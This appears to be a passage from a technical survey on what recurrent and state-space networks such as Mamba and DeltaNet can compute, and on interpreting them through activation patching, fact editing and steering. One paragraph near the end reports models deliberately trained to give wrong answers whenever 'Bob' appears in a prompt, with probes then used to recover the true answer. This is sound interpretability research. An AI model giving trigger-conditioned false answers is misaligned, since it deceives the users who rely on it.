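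where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data $n$ is 0, because the empty continuation counts. With $G = 0.1$, each additional symbol in the shorter string makes $G^{-m}$ ten times as large. Longer strings have fewer continuations in the training data, but $N$ only falls by about half with each symbol, which is not enough to cancel this effect.

### Three predictions about mergers

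The first prediction is that two states merge only if their strings require the same outputs after every possible continuation. In the trained network, all 103,460 merged pairs of states met this condition. For parity, this follows from the zero training penalty alone. Odd and even strings need different outputs, so a network that gets all the training strings right can't give an odd and an even string the same hidden state. The result confirms that the mergers were harmless, but it doesn't show that continuity caused them.

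The second prediction, which is more specific to the theory, is that states merge only if their strings are long enough. In the experiment, states merged only when the shorter string was above a threshold length. Because short strings keep their own states, the final automaton should contain redundant states. It had many more than the two that parity needs, and a standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. Many pairs of states above the threshold also stayed separate. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these pairs never came close enough during training for the effect to act on them.

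According to the third prediction, mergers require enough training data and small enough starting weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and tested the networks on strings of 100 symbols. All the networks learned their training data, but a sharp boundary separated those that performed at chance on the longer strings from those that were 100% accurate. Since $C$ is unknown, the theory predicts that a boundary exists and which way it slopes, but not how much data a particular network will need.

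The simple model doesn't explain why the tree forms first, because in that model two states that will merge only move closer together. A second version lets the two states change at different speeds during training, so they can move apart before they merge. The difference in speed should be greatest when one string is much longer than the other, since the network applies the update map more times to a longer string, which makes its state respond more strongly to changes in the weights. In the experiment, pairs of strings with very different lengths were more likely to move apart before merging.

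Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh instead of ReLU, and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. Some of these tasks should be harder to generalise than parity, where the current output identifies the state, because two states can have the same output and differ only in the outputs that follow further input. The data contain no non-empty continuations of the longest training strings, so the training loss doesn't prevent the network from wrongly merging those that have the same output but lead to different states.

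The extracted automaton also treats hidden states as identical when they are only very close. Inferring from it that the network answers correctly at any length therefore assumes that these small differences don't grow. They will shrink if the update map pulls nearby states together, as it does around a stable fixed point, and the test with 10,000 symbols suggests that this happens. Whether any choice of weights lets an architecture compute parity is a separate question, which depends on the algebra of its update map.

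### When the state is a set of probabilities

After reading a string, a finite automaton is in one definite state. Some sources of text have a hidden state, to which even an ideal observer can only assign probabilities. One example is a hidden Markov process, which moves between a few states at random and emits a symbol at each step.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and otherwise a 0. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting state gives A a probability of 0.5. The first symbol is a 1. The probability that the process was in A when it emitted this symbol is

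$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2$$

The probability that it is in A now, allowing for a possible switch, is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. After a second 1 it is 0.16, and after a third 0.14. Every further 1 lowers it slightly, so it has infinitely many possible values, and no finite automaton can track them all exactly.

In general, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to $j$. If the row vector $b$ contains the observer's probabilities, or beliefs, the update is

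$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } b\,T^{(x)}}$$

Without the division, this is a product with one matrix per symbol, as in a weighted automaton. The division can be left until the end of the string.

A network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible has to distinguish histories that lead to different predictions. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests the stronger idea that the network's activations have the same geometry as an observer's beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating the symbols. If the process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, because its three probabilities add up to 1. For one such process, Mess3, the theory predicts that these points form a fractal. In transformers trained on Mess3's output, a linear projection of the final residual stream (the vector that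 each layer updates for every token) closely matched this fractal.

Like the theory of group multiplication, this theory uses the source of the data to predict what a network will store, before anyone examines the network. But a linear projection is still a kind of probe, so a match with the prediction doesn't establish that the network uses the beliefs.

These experiments used transformers, not recurrent networks. To predict optimally far into the future, a recurrent network would have to store in its hidden state everything in the observer's beliefs that bears on later symbols, but it wouldn't have to store this information linearly. The small GRUs that repeated lists kept almost every item in a form that linear probes could not read, so failing to recover the beliefs with a linear projection would not prove that they were missing.

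## Counting and state tracking: what the algebra of a recurrence predicts

An architecture fixes the form of the update map before training starts, and for some tasks, no choice of weights will work. Proving this for a task lets us predict that every network with that architecture will fail at it, including networks not yet trained.

### Counting with an LSTM

The language $a^nb^n$ contains the strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. No finite automaton recognises it, because $n$ has no upper limit. A machine with a counter can recognise it by adding 1 for each *a*, subtracting 1 for each *b* and checking that the counter ends at zero.

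Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argued that an LSTM can work as a counter and a GRU can't. If the LSTM's forget and input gates are at 1 and the candidate value is 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, its cell adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b*. A GRU's units stay between −1 and 1, so it can fit in a longer count only by taking smaller steps, and with limited precision the steps eventually become too small to register. An Elman network with tanh has the same problem. With ReLU it can count, using one unit for the *a*s, another for the *b*s and a readout that compares them.

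Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on $a^nb^n$ up to $n = 100$ and on $a^nb^nc^n$ up to $n = 50$:

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | right up to $n = 256$ | accepts one *b* too many from $n = 39$ |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | right up to $n = 100$ | accepts $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$ |
| 1,000 random strings for $a^nb^n$ | 100% | 87.0% |
| 1,000 random strings for $a^nb^nc^n$ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

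The LSTM's errors are consistent with it using a counter. Its gates were not quite at their limits, so the steps up and down differed slightly in size. For example, if each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* subtracts 0.98, the cell is at 1 after a hundred of each, and one more *b* brings it close to zero. The trained LSTM made this kind of error above $n = 256$, where it started to reject $a^nb^n$ and accept $a^nb^{n+1}$.

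The argument about ranges implies that a GRU must fail at some length, but not that it fails at 39, since a 32-bit number between −1 and 1 can easily represent a hundred distinct steps. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the GRU's solution is hard to find and maintain because it needs gates at precise intermediate values, whereas the LSTM only has to push its gates to their limits.

### Parity and the sign of a multiplier

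Parity seems easier, because a network only has to remember whether the number of ones is odd or even. A linear recurrence with one unit has the form

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where the multiplier $a$ and the increment $b$ depend only on the current symbol. In Mamba the multiplier is always positive, because it is an exponential.

Suppose the input consists of ones only, so that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. If $a$ is not negative, a higher old state never leads to a lower new state. So if the first 1 raises the state, the second can't lower it, and neither can any later one. The state moves in one direction until it settles or grows beyond all limits, whereas parity requires it to go back and forth. A multiplier of −1 does exactly that. In this table, both networks leave the state alone when they read a 0:

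| Effect of a 1 | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Multiply by 0.5 and add 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

In the first row, the sign gives the parity of a string of any length. In the second, the state approaches 2 and rounds to 2.000 after any run of twelve or more ones.

With a multiplier of 1 and an increment of 1, the state is the number of ones, which determines the parity. But the readout would have to distinguish odd counts from even counts, however large they get.

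*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proved that stacking layers doesn't help. On a long run of ones, the first layer settles, so the second receives an almost constant input and settles too. With non-negative multipliers and finite precision, diagonal models can recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles. Such models can therefore remember the last bit written and match brackets up to a fixed depth.

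The theorem predicts, before any training, which regular languages are possible and which are impossible. Sarrof and colleagues tested this by training Mamba on 18 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. Mamba learned all 11 star-free languages and handled strings of 51 to 100 symbols perfectly, but did poorly on the other seven. It also learned nine languages that need an unbounded counter, such as $a^nb^n$, but was less reliable on longer strings.

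Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended the limit to recurrences with non-diagonal matrices. To compute parity, at least one layer needs a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. Their proof uses a string that repeats a single symbol, and alternating symbols can get around the limit. Let *a* multiply the state by $A$ and *b* by $B$:

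$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ and $B$ each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, yet applying their product repeatedly moves the state through a cycle of six values: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a cycle of this kind to prove that linear recurrences with non-negative eigenvalues can recognise whether a string consists of *ab* repeated an even number of times. The matrices in its proof don't have the form that Gated DeltaNet requires.

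### Following five shuffled objects

Suppose five balls lie in a row, and someone swaps the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball that began in position 5 is now in position 3. There are 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track any number of swaps, and an Elman network can simulate it. Many linear recurrences probably can't do this task.

The reason lies in the group of rearrangements. Doing an operation $g$, then an operation $h$, then undoing $g$, then undoing $h$ changes nothing if the order of operations doesn't matter. For the symmetries of a triangle, this procedure yields only the three rotations, and applying it again to the rotations yields only "doing nothing". The group therefore breaks down into commuting parts in two stages. Mathematicians call groups that break down in this way solvable. For five objects, the procedure generates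 the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, and applying it to these generates the same 60 again, so the group never breaks down into commuting parts.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and S4, an earlier state-space model, can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Fixed-depth circuits can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. In a diagonal recurrence, the effect of an early token is a product of ordinary numbers, and these circuits can multiply many numbers at once. Following five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, so these circuits can't do it unless the two classes are the same. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so this impossibility result is conditional, unlike the theorem about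 parity. Transformers are also limited to TC⁰, which is why Merrill and colleagues call the state of these recurrent models an illusion.

The result matters in practice because other tasks contain the same problem. Merrill and colleagues translate swaps into lines of Python code, stories about people who trade coins, and chess moves written as pairs of squares. A model that could always work out the final position of such a chess game could also track five shuffled objects.

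Merrill and colleagues tested three groups with 60 elements each, so that only the structure differed: the even rearrangements of five objects, which form an unsolvable group; a solvable group in which order also matters; and addition modulo 60. One-layer Elman-type networks learned all three at every length tested. Mamba, S4 and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer for the two groups in which order matters. The theorem predicts this only for the unsolvable group. The solvable group in which order matters is within TC⁰, so either these architectures can't express everything in TC⁰ or training fails to find a solution that exists.

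### Architectures with reflections

Merrill and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the current token determines a full matrix for the update, much as each character has its own matrix in the switched networks of Foerster and colleagues. One layer was then enough for all three groups, and the recurrence was still linear, so a computer could process many positions at once. But full matrices require a lot of computation in a large model.

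Grazzi and colleagues found a cheaper change. DeltaNet, the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet, multiplies its state by

$$I - \beta k k^\top$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Both depend on the token. For $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives the matrix on the left below. Doubling $\beta$ gives the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

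The left matrix turns the state (3, 7) into (5, 5), which no longer shows which number came first. The right matrix is a reflection that swaps two objects, turning (3, 7) into (7, 3). Grazzi and colleagues therefore replaced $\beta$ with $2\beta$ throughout, which lets one eigenvalue go down to −1 without additional computation. In Mamba, they replaced each multiplier $s$ with $2s - 1$.

They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect accuracy. These are the best of three runs:

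| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | With brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, extended | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, extended | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

Both extended models solve parity, as the theory allows. Grazzi and colleagues also proved that counting modulo 3, or any other number that is not a power of two, requires matrices whose product has complex eigenvalues. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, which fits Mamba's low score on modular arithmetic. DeltaNet can meet the requirement because two successive reflections can produce a rotation.

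The theory also predicts how hard each version of the shuffling task is. One reflection performs one swap, and an arbitrary rearrangement of five objects takes up to four swaps. When every token was a single swap, an extended DeltaNet with one layer learned the task completely, while the original DeltaNet with five layers hardly worked beyond the training length. When one token could rearrange all five objects, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. When four tokens described each rearrangement, which allowed four reflections, an extended DeltaNet with five layers worked well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. Mamba did poorly on every version, with or without the extension.

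*DeltaProduct* (2025) instead applies several such steps for each token. More steps move the recurrence from DeltaNet towards a full matrix, but Grazzi and colleagues report that the computation it requires rises in proportion to the number of steps. They proved that, with enough reflections and layers, the model can simulate any finite automaton, although the number of layers in their construction may grow exponentially with the number of states.

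These abilities have made less difference to how well models handle ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues found that extended language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably but predicted held-out text slightly worse than the originals. The extended DeltaNet models did better on code and mathematics, where tracking state should matter more.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes negative eigenvalues as important for state tracking in DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. It still combines recurrence with attention, because tracking state doesn't help a model recall details of earlier text. Other researchers have tried structured sparse matrices, or have returned to nonlinear updates, as in *M$^2$RNN* (2026), whose state is a matrix.

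### Two layers that count to four

To predict what a stack of layers can do, we need to know how their operations combine. The transition monoid of a machine is the set of all state changes that input strings can cause. For parity it has two elements, "keep" and "flip". If we add a symbol that resets the state to "Even", it has four, because a string can then also set the state to "Even" or "Odd" regardless of what it was before. These two changes have no inverse, so the monoid is not a group.

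Two parity layers can count modulo 4 if the lower one controls the upper one. Let each layer hold 1 or −1. On every 1 in the input, the lower layer flips. The upper layer flips only when the lower one goes from −1 back to 1, like the carry in binary addition:

| Ones read | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Without the control, each layer could only keep or flip its state on a 1, so two 1s would always return both layers to their starting states.

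The wreath product collects everything that such an arrangement could do. Each of its elements consists of a change $m$ for the lower layer and a rule $\varphi$ that chooses a change for the upper layer according to the lower layer's old state:

$$(q_1, q_2) \mapsto \big(m(q_1),\ \varphi(q_1)(q_2)\big)$$

In this example, $m$ has two possible values and $\varphi$ has $2 \times 2$, so the wreath product has eight elements. Reading a 1 corresponds to the element with $m$ = flip, $\varphi(1)$ = keep and $\varphi(-1)$ = flip. Repeating this element produces four different changes, which form the network's transition monoid.

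In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) proved that the transition monoid of a deep recurrent network always lies inside the wreath product of its layers' monoids. They combined this with Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite monoid can be built with wreath products from two types of component: a one-bit memory that can be set but not flipped, and simple groups, which can't be broken down further. So if a task requires a certain simple group, at least one layer has to supply it. For example, counting modulo 3 requires the group of order 3, so a network can't do it if none of its layers supplies that group, however many layers it has.

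### How the computer stores numbers

The groups a layer can supply depend on its arithmetic as well as its equation. Nowak and colleagues studied diagonal recurrences in floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, which rounds each result to one of finitely many values. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and neither does adding a constant or multiplying by a non-negative number. If such an update increases the state, repeating it can therefore never return the state to its earlier value. The layer contains no cycles and supplies no group, so again it cannot compute parity.

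Multiplying values by a negative number reverses their order. The only permutation of a list that reverses the order of its values is the one that flips the whole list, and flipping it twice restores it. A layer with negative multipliers can therefore produce only cycles of length two.

Unsigned integers behave differently because they wrap around. With four bits, the number after 15 is 0, so 15 + 8 gives 7 and 7 + 8 gives 15. If the state starts at 15, the multiplier is always 1, and each 1 in the input adds 8, the string 1101 produces the states 7, 15, 15 and 7. The state is 7 after an odd number of 1s and 15 after an even number, so it tracks parity without a negative multiplier. Adding 1 instead of 8 counts the 1s modulo 16.

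| Multipliers | Arithmetic | Cycles in one layer | Cycles with more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | floating-point | none | none |
| Positive or negative | floating-point | 2 | any power of two |
| Non-negative | unsigned integers with $p$ bits | powers of two up to $2^p$ | any power of two |

The claim in the paper's abstract that the integer version can count modulo every even number is too strong. A corollary in the appendix rules out every modulus that is not a power of two, including even numbers such as 6.

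The theorem of Sarrof and colleagues assumes a number format with limited precision after the point but no limit on the size of a number. Numbers in this format never wrap around, so the theorem doesn't extend to integers that do. Nowak and colleagues present the integer example as a case in which the theorem fails, but the theorem holds as stated. Many quantised networks clamp large results to the highest allowed value instead of wrapping around. Clamping preserves order, so the argument against parity applies to them too.

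Clamping can also make a formula that looks linear compute a nonlinear function. Suppose a computer clamps every result to the range from −8 to 8, and a formula subtracts 8 from a number and then adds 8. Starting with −3, the subtraction gives −11, which is clamped to −8, and the addition gives 0. Starting with 3, the same steps give −5 and then 3. The two steps therefore compute ReLU. Nowak and colleagues use this to show that a full-matrix recurrence that looks linear can imitate any finite automaton.

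The order of the calculations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ is 0, because $1 + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$, while $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ is 1. Parallel training of linear recurrences relies on regrouping such calculations. The algebra of Nowak and colleagues applies only if the computer finishes the update for one token before it starts the next.

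### Turing machines or finite automata?

The same differences explain why some researchers have proved that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, and others that they are only finite automata. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the stronger claim in 1992, assuming unlimited precision and time. In constructions of this kind, the network stores a whole stack of symbols in one number $g$. To add a zero, for example, it replaces $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$. Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit number is full after about 15 symbols.

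A network with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite automaton by definition. Korsky and Berwick, in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata at finite precision. Such ReLU networks are at least as powerful as an automaton with a stack when precision is arbitrary.

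The claims refer to different machines:

| Numbers | Result |
|---|---|
| Unlimited precision and time | Elman networks can simulate a Turing machine |
| Unlimited size, limited precision after the point | LSTMs and ReLU networks can count, GRUs can't |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Mamba is limited to TC⁰ |
| Fixed number of bits | every recurrent network is a finite automaton |

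Real networks belong in the last row, but that description isn't always the most useful. A counter in a 32-bit LSTM stops at $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, because adding 1 no longer changes its value. Describing it as an automaton would take millions of states, so it is much simpler to say that it counts, which is equally accurate for any string the network is likely to read.

### From possible weights to trained ones

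These theorems concern what an architecture could compute with the right weights, which training often fails to find. Grazzi and colleagues also tested the sLSTM, a nonlinear descendant of the LSTM that can in principle follow any finite automaton. It scored 0.787 on modular arithmetic without brackets. Its developers had reported 1.00, which Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce. Conversely, a model that can't compute parity at every length could still get all strings up to some length right, for instance by memorising them.

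A theorem also does not show how a trained network solves a task. Weiss and colleagues had to plot their LSTM's cell values to find out whether it counted. The plot clearly showed the counting mechanism as the LSTM read a thousand *a*s and a thousand *b*s, even though the network misclassified the string. Some GRU units seemed to count within a limited range but became erratic after about 1,750 letters.

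## Circuits and causal tests in Mamba language models

Lakretz and colleagues found an LSTM's number units by switching off each of its 1,300 units in turn. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba language model has 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels, and every channel has its own small hidden state. With so many components, researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one task, and use interventions to test whether the model depends on it. Most of their tools come from work on transformers. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that this transformer research had not addressed how recurrent layers store and update information, or how to trace causal effects from one state to the next.

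### Inside a Mamba layer

Every Mamba layer adds its output to the residual stream, which passes upwards through the layers at one position in the text. The hidden states pass from token to token within a layer. At each token, a layer does the following:

1. Two matrices turn the residual stream into two longer vectors, one for the main path and one for the gate. Each coordinate of the main path is a channel.
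2. A short convolution mixes each channel's value with its values at up to three earlier tokens, using fixed weights. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives the result $x_t$.
3. Each channel feeds its value into a recurrence.
4. The layer multiplies the recurrence's output by the SiLU of the gate vector. A third matrix, the output matrix, maps the product back to the size of the residual stream.

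For one channel, the recurrence is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a}\odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\cdot h_t + D\,x_t$$

The learned vector $a$ is negative, and the step size $\Delta_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token. $B_t$ sets where in the state the channel writes, and $C_t$ sets what it reads. Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between tokens.

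Unrolling the recurrence gives every earlier token a weight, as Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf pointed out in 2024. Apart from the term $D\,x_t$, the output is $y_t = \sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,x_s$, where

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \sum_m C_{t,m}\; e^{a_m(\Delta_{s+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}\;\Delta_s B_{s,m}$$

and $m$ runs over the coordinates of the state. This resembles attention, in which a query from the current token meets a key from an earlier one. Here $C_t$ acts as the query and $\Delta_s B_s$ as the key. With a single coordinate, $a = -1$ and $B = C = 1$, the weights at the third token depend on the step sizes as follows:

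| Step sizes | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2, 0.1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

Unlike a transformer's attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, Mamba's implicit attention weights can be negative and have no fixed sum. A transformer can also give a word almost no attention for a thousand tokens and then attend to it at full strength. In Mamba, a single large step size shrinks everything a channel has stored, and no later token can reverse this.

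A large weight on one position may reflect the word before it, because the convolution has already mixed neighbouring tokens into $x_s$.

### Activation patching on one fact

Weights between tokens show where information could flow. Activation patching tests which internal values a particular answer depends on. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should continue with "basketball". It takes three runs:

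1. In the clean run, the model reads this prompt, and the researcher saves its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads the same prompt with "Pelé" as the subject and predicts "soccer".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Pelé prompt again, but the researcher replaces one internal value with the saved one. Everything that depends on this value changes with it.

If $p$, $p^*$ and $p^*_{\text{patched}}$ are the probabilities of "basketball" in the three runs, the indirect effect of the value is

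$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patched}} - p^*}{p - p^*}$$

With made-up probabilities of 0.80, 0.02 and 0.41, the effect is (0.41 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.5, so this value alone restores half of the difference. The replacement comes from a real sentence, so it disturbs the model less than setting the value to zero might.

Sharma and colleagues averaged the effect of patching over 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Up to layer 46, patching the residual stream had a strong effect only at the last token of the subject. In later layers, it had an effect at the last token of the prompt. This resembles earlier findings in transformers, which gather facts about a subject at its last token and later move the relevant one to the end of the prompt. Patching the outputs of Mamba's recurrence had an effect mainly at the end of the prompt, much like patching attention in transformers. However,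 unlike the feedforward layers of transformers, no Mamba component had a strong effect only at the subject.

Sharma and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between tokens. Researchers can do this in a transformer by cutting the attention from one token to another, but in Mamba the convolution, its nonlinearity and the recurrence make it hard to remove one token's contribution to another. They therefore hid a token from all later ones by replacing its input to the convolution with an average value, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject around layers 43 to 48 markedly lowered the probability of the right answer, which fits the patching results. Blocking the other words in early and middle layers lowered it by up to 50%. Because the tokens in between also lose the information, the method can't show whether the information travels directly to the end.

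### Editing facts and moving names

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change it there. Sharma and colleagues used ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix so that the vector for a subject produces a new answer. For example, an edit might make the model name Emmanuel Macron as the president of England. The edit should also work when the prompt is paraphrased, and it should not change the model's answers about other presidents.

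On 2,000 test cases, edits to any of the three large matrices in a layer worked well across a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix gave the best results. Edits to the gate matrix suddenly became less reliable in some middle layers, although it had seemed a natural place to edit because the gate's effects were concentrated at the subject. Because edits can succeed in so many places, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model had stored the original fact there.

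In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers predicts the name that completes a pair of sentences. In one example, the first sentence names three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and the second begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the next word should be "Lucas". The model was right about 96% of the time.

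Patching suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. To find out which layers need to move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, but only 18% included layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to process names mostly at their own token positions.

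In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name to the next token, and the recurrence reads it from there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the recurrence's input for each name over many sentences. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another made the new name score higher than the original in more than 95% of cases. This worked across the first three name positions but much less well between those positions and the ones in the second sentence. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as repeated.

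The successful swaps are strong evidence that layer 39 uses these vectors. They do not show how the model identifies the missing name, or how later layers turn the result into a prediction.

### Looking up an association

The convolution's shift also appeared in a simpler task, associative recall. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on this task. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3, because the key C was paired with the value 3 earlier in the sequence.

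The known solution in transformers, induction, uses both layers. The first layer copies information about the key to its value, and the second finds the value whose key matches the query. Arora and colleagues replaced the key with another token, then restored the second layer's original input at one position. The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with 256-dimensional vectors. The Based model alternates convolutions with a simplified, linear form of attention.

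| Model | Unaltered | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In Mamba and DeltaNet, the information had already reached the query by the end of the first layer. Patching inside Mamba's first layer showed that, in nine of the ten models that learned the task to some extent, the convolution had moved the key to the position of the next key, F in the example. A convolution that spans C, 3 and F can pass the key and its value together to the recurrence, which then only has to retrieve the pair.

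Mamba failed to learn this task without a convolution that reaches at least one token back. Arora and colleagues then used sentences from an artificial grammar, in which related tokens need not be adjacent. A Mamba without convolutions reached 93.4% on these sentences. Patching showed that it had learned the two-layer solution, so the architecture alone did not determine the mechanism.

How much recall depends on the convolution is still in dispute, because a poorly chosen learning rate can also make a model without one fail. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, added and removed convolutions in one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters. With 32 pairs to remember, accuracy in percent was:

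| Model | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 |

When neither model had a convolution, tuning the learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet to 87.0% but Mamba-2 to only 17.2%. The objection is therefore largely right for Gated DeltaNet but not for this version of Mamba-2. Boesch and Wee wrote this version themselves, and it trains less well than the official one.

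In a second test, accuracy fell to chance when distracting tokens followed just four pairs. Gradually increasing the distance during training raised the same architecture's accuracy from 2.1% to 100%, although only seven of ten runs succeeded. A failure that looks like a limit of the fixed-size state can therefore come from how the model was trained.

### Steering a recurrent model

Interventions can also change a model's general behaviour. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three tools from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model.

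The first tool is a steering vector, the average activation when the model shows a behaviour minus the average when it shows the opposite. Adding a multiple of this vector shifts the model towards the behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on flattery or refusals. Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the hidden state. They added one for "Use French" to RWKV's state once, just before its answer, and the model then wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering just one, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

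The second tool, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" was in the prompt. They then trained probes to detect the right answer on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". The best type of probe ranked a true statement above a false one 78% of the time in Mamba and 75% in the transformer (chance is 50%). These are averages over eleven tasks, and the probe was near chance on two arithmetic ones. The tools thus worked on Mamba too, but none of them identified a circuit.

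Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a weak point to steer in a Mamba with 130 million parameters. They did this partly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually allow many more features than the activations have coordinates, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. Mohan and colleagues instead compressed 768 coordinates into 230 features, so the features summarise the activations rather than each having one meaning. These features correlated most closely with the strength of the activations, at 0.87.

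A separate analysis of the weights identified layer 20 of 24 as a bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues divided its activations into 768 subspaces and found 668 that varied strongly with the step size. They multiplied the 435 most important of these by 5 and another 155 by 2. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at finding a fact hidden in a longer text, and from 66.7% to 76.0% on a question-answering test. Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27%.

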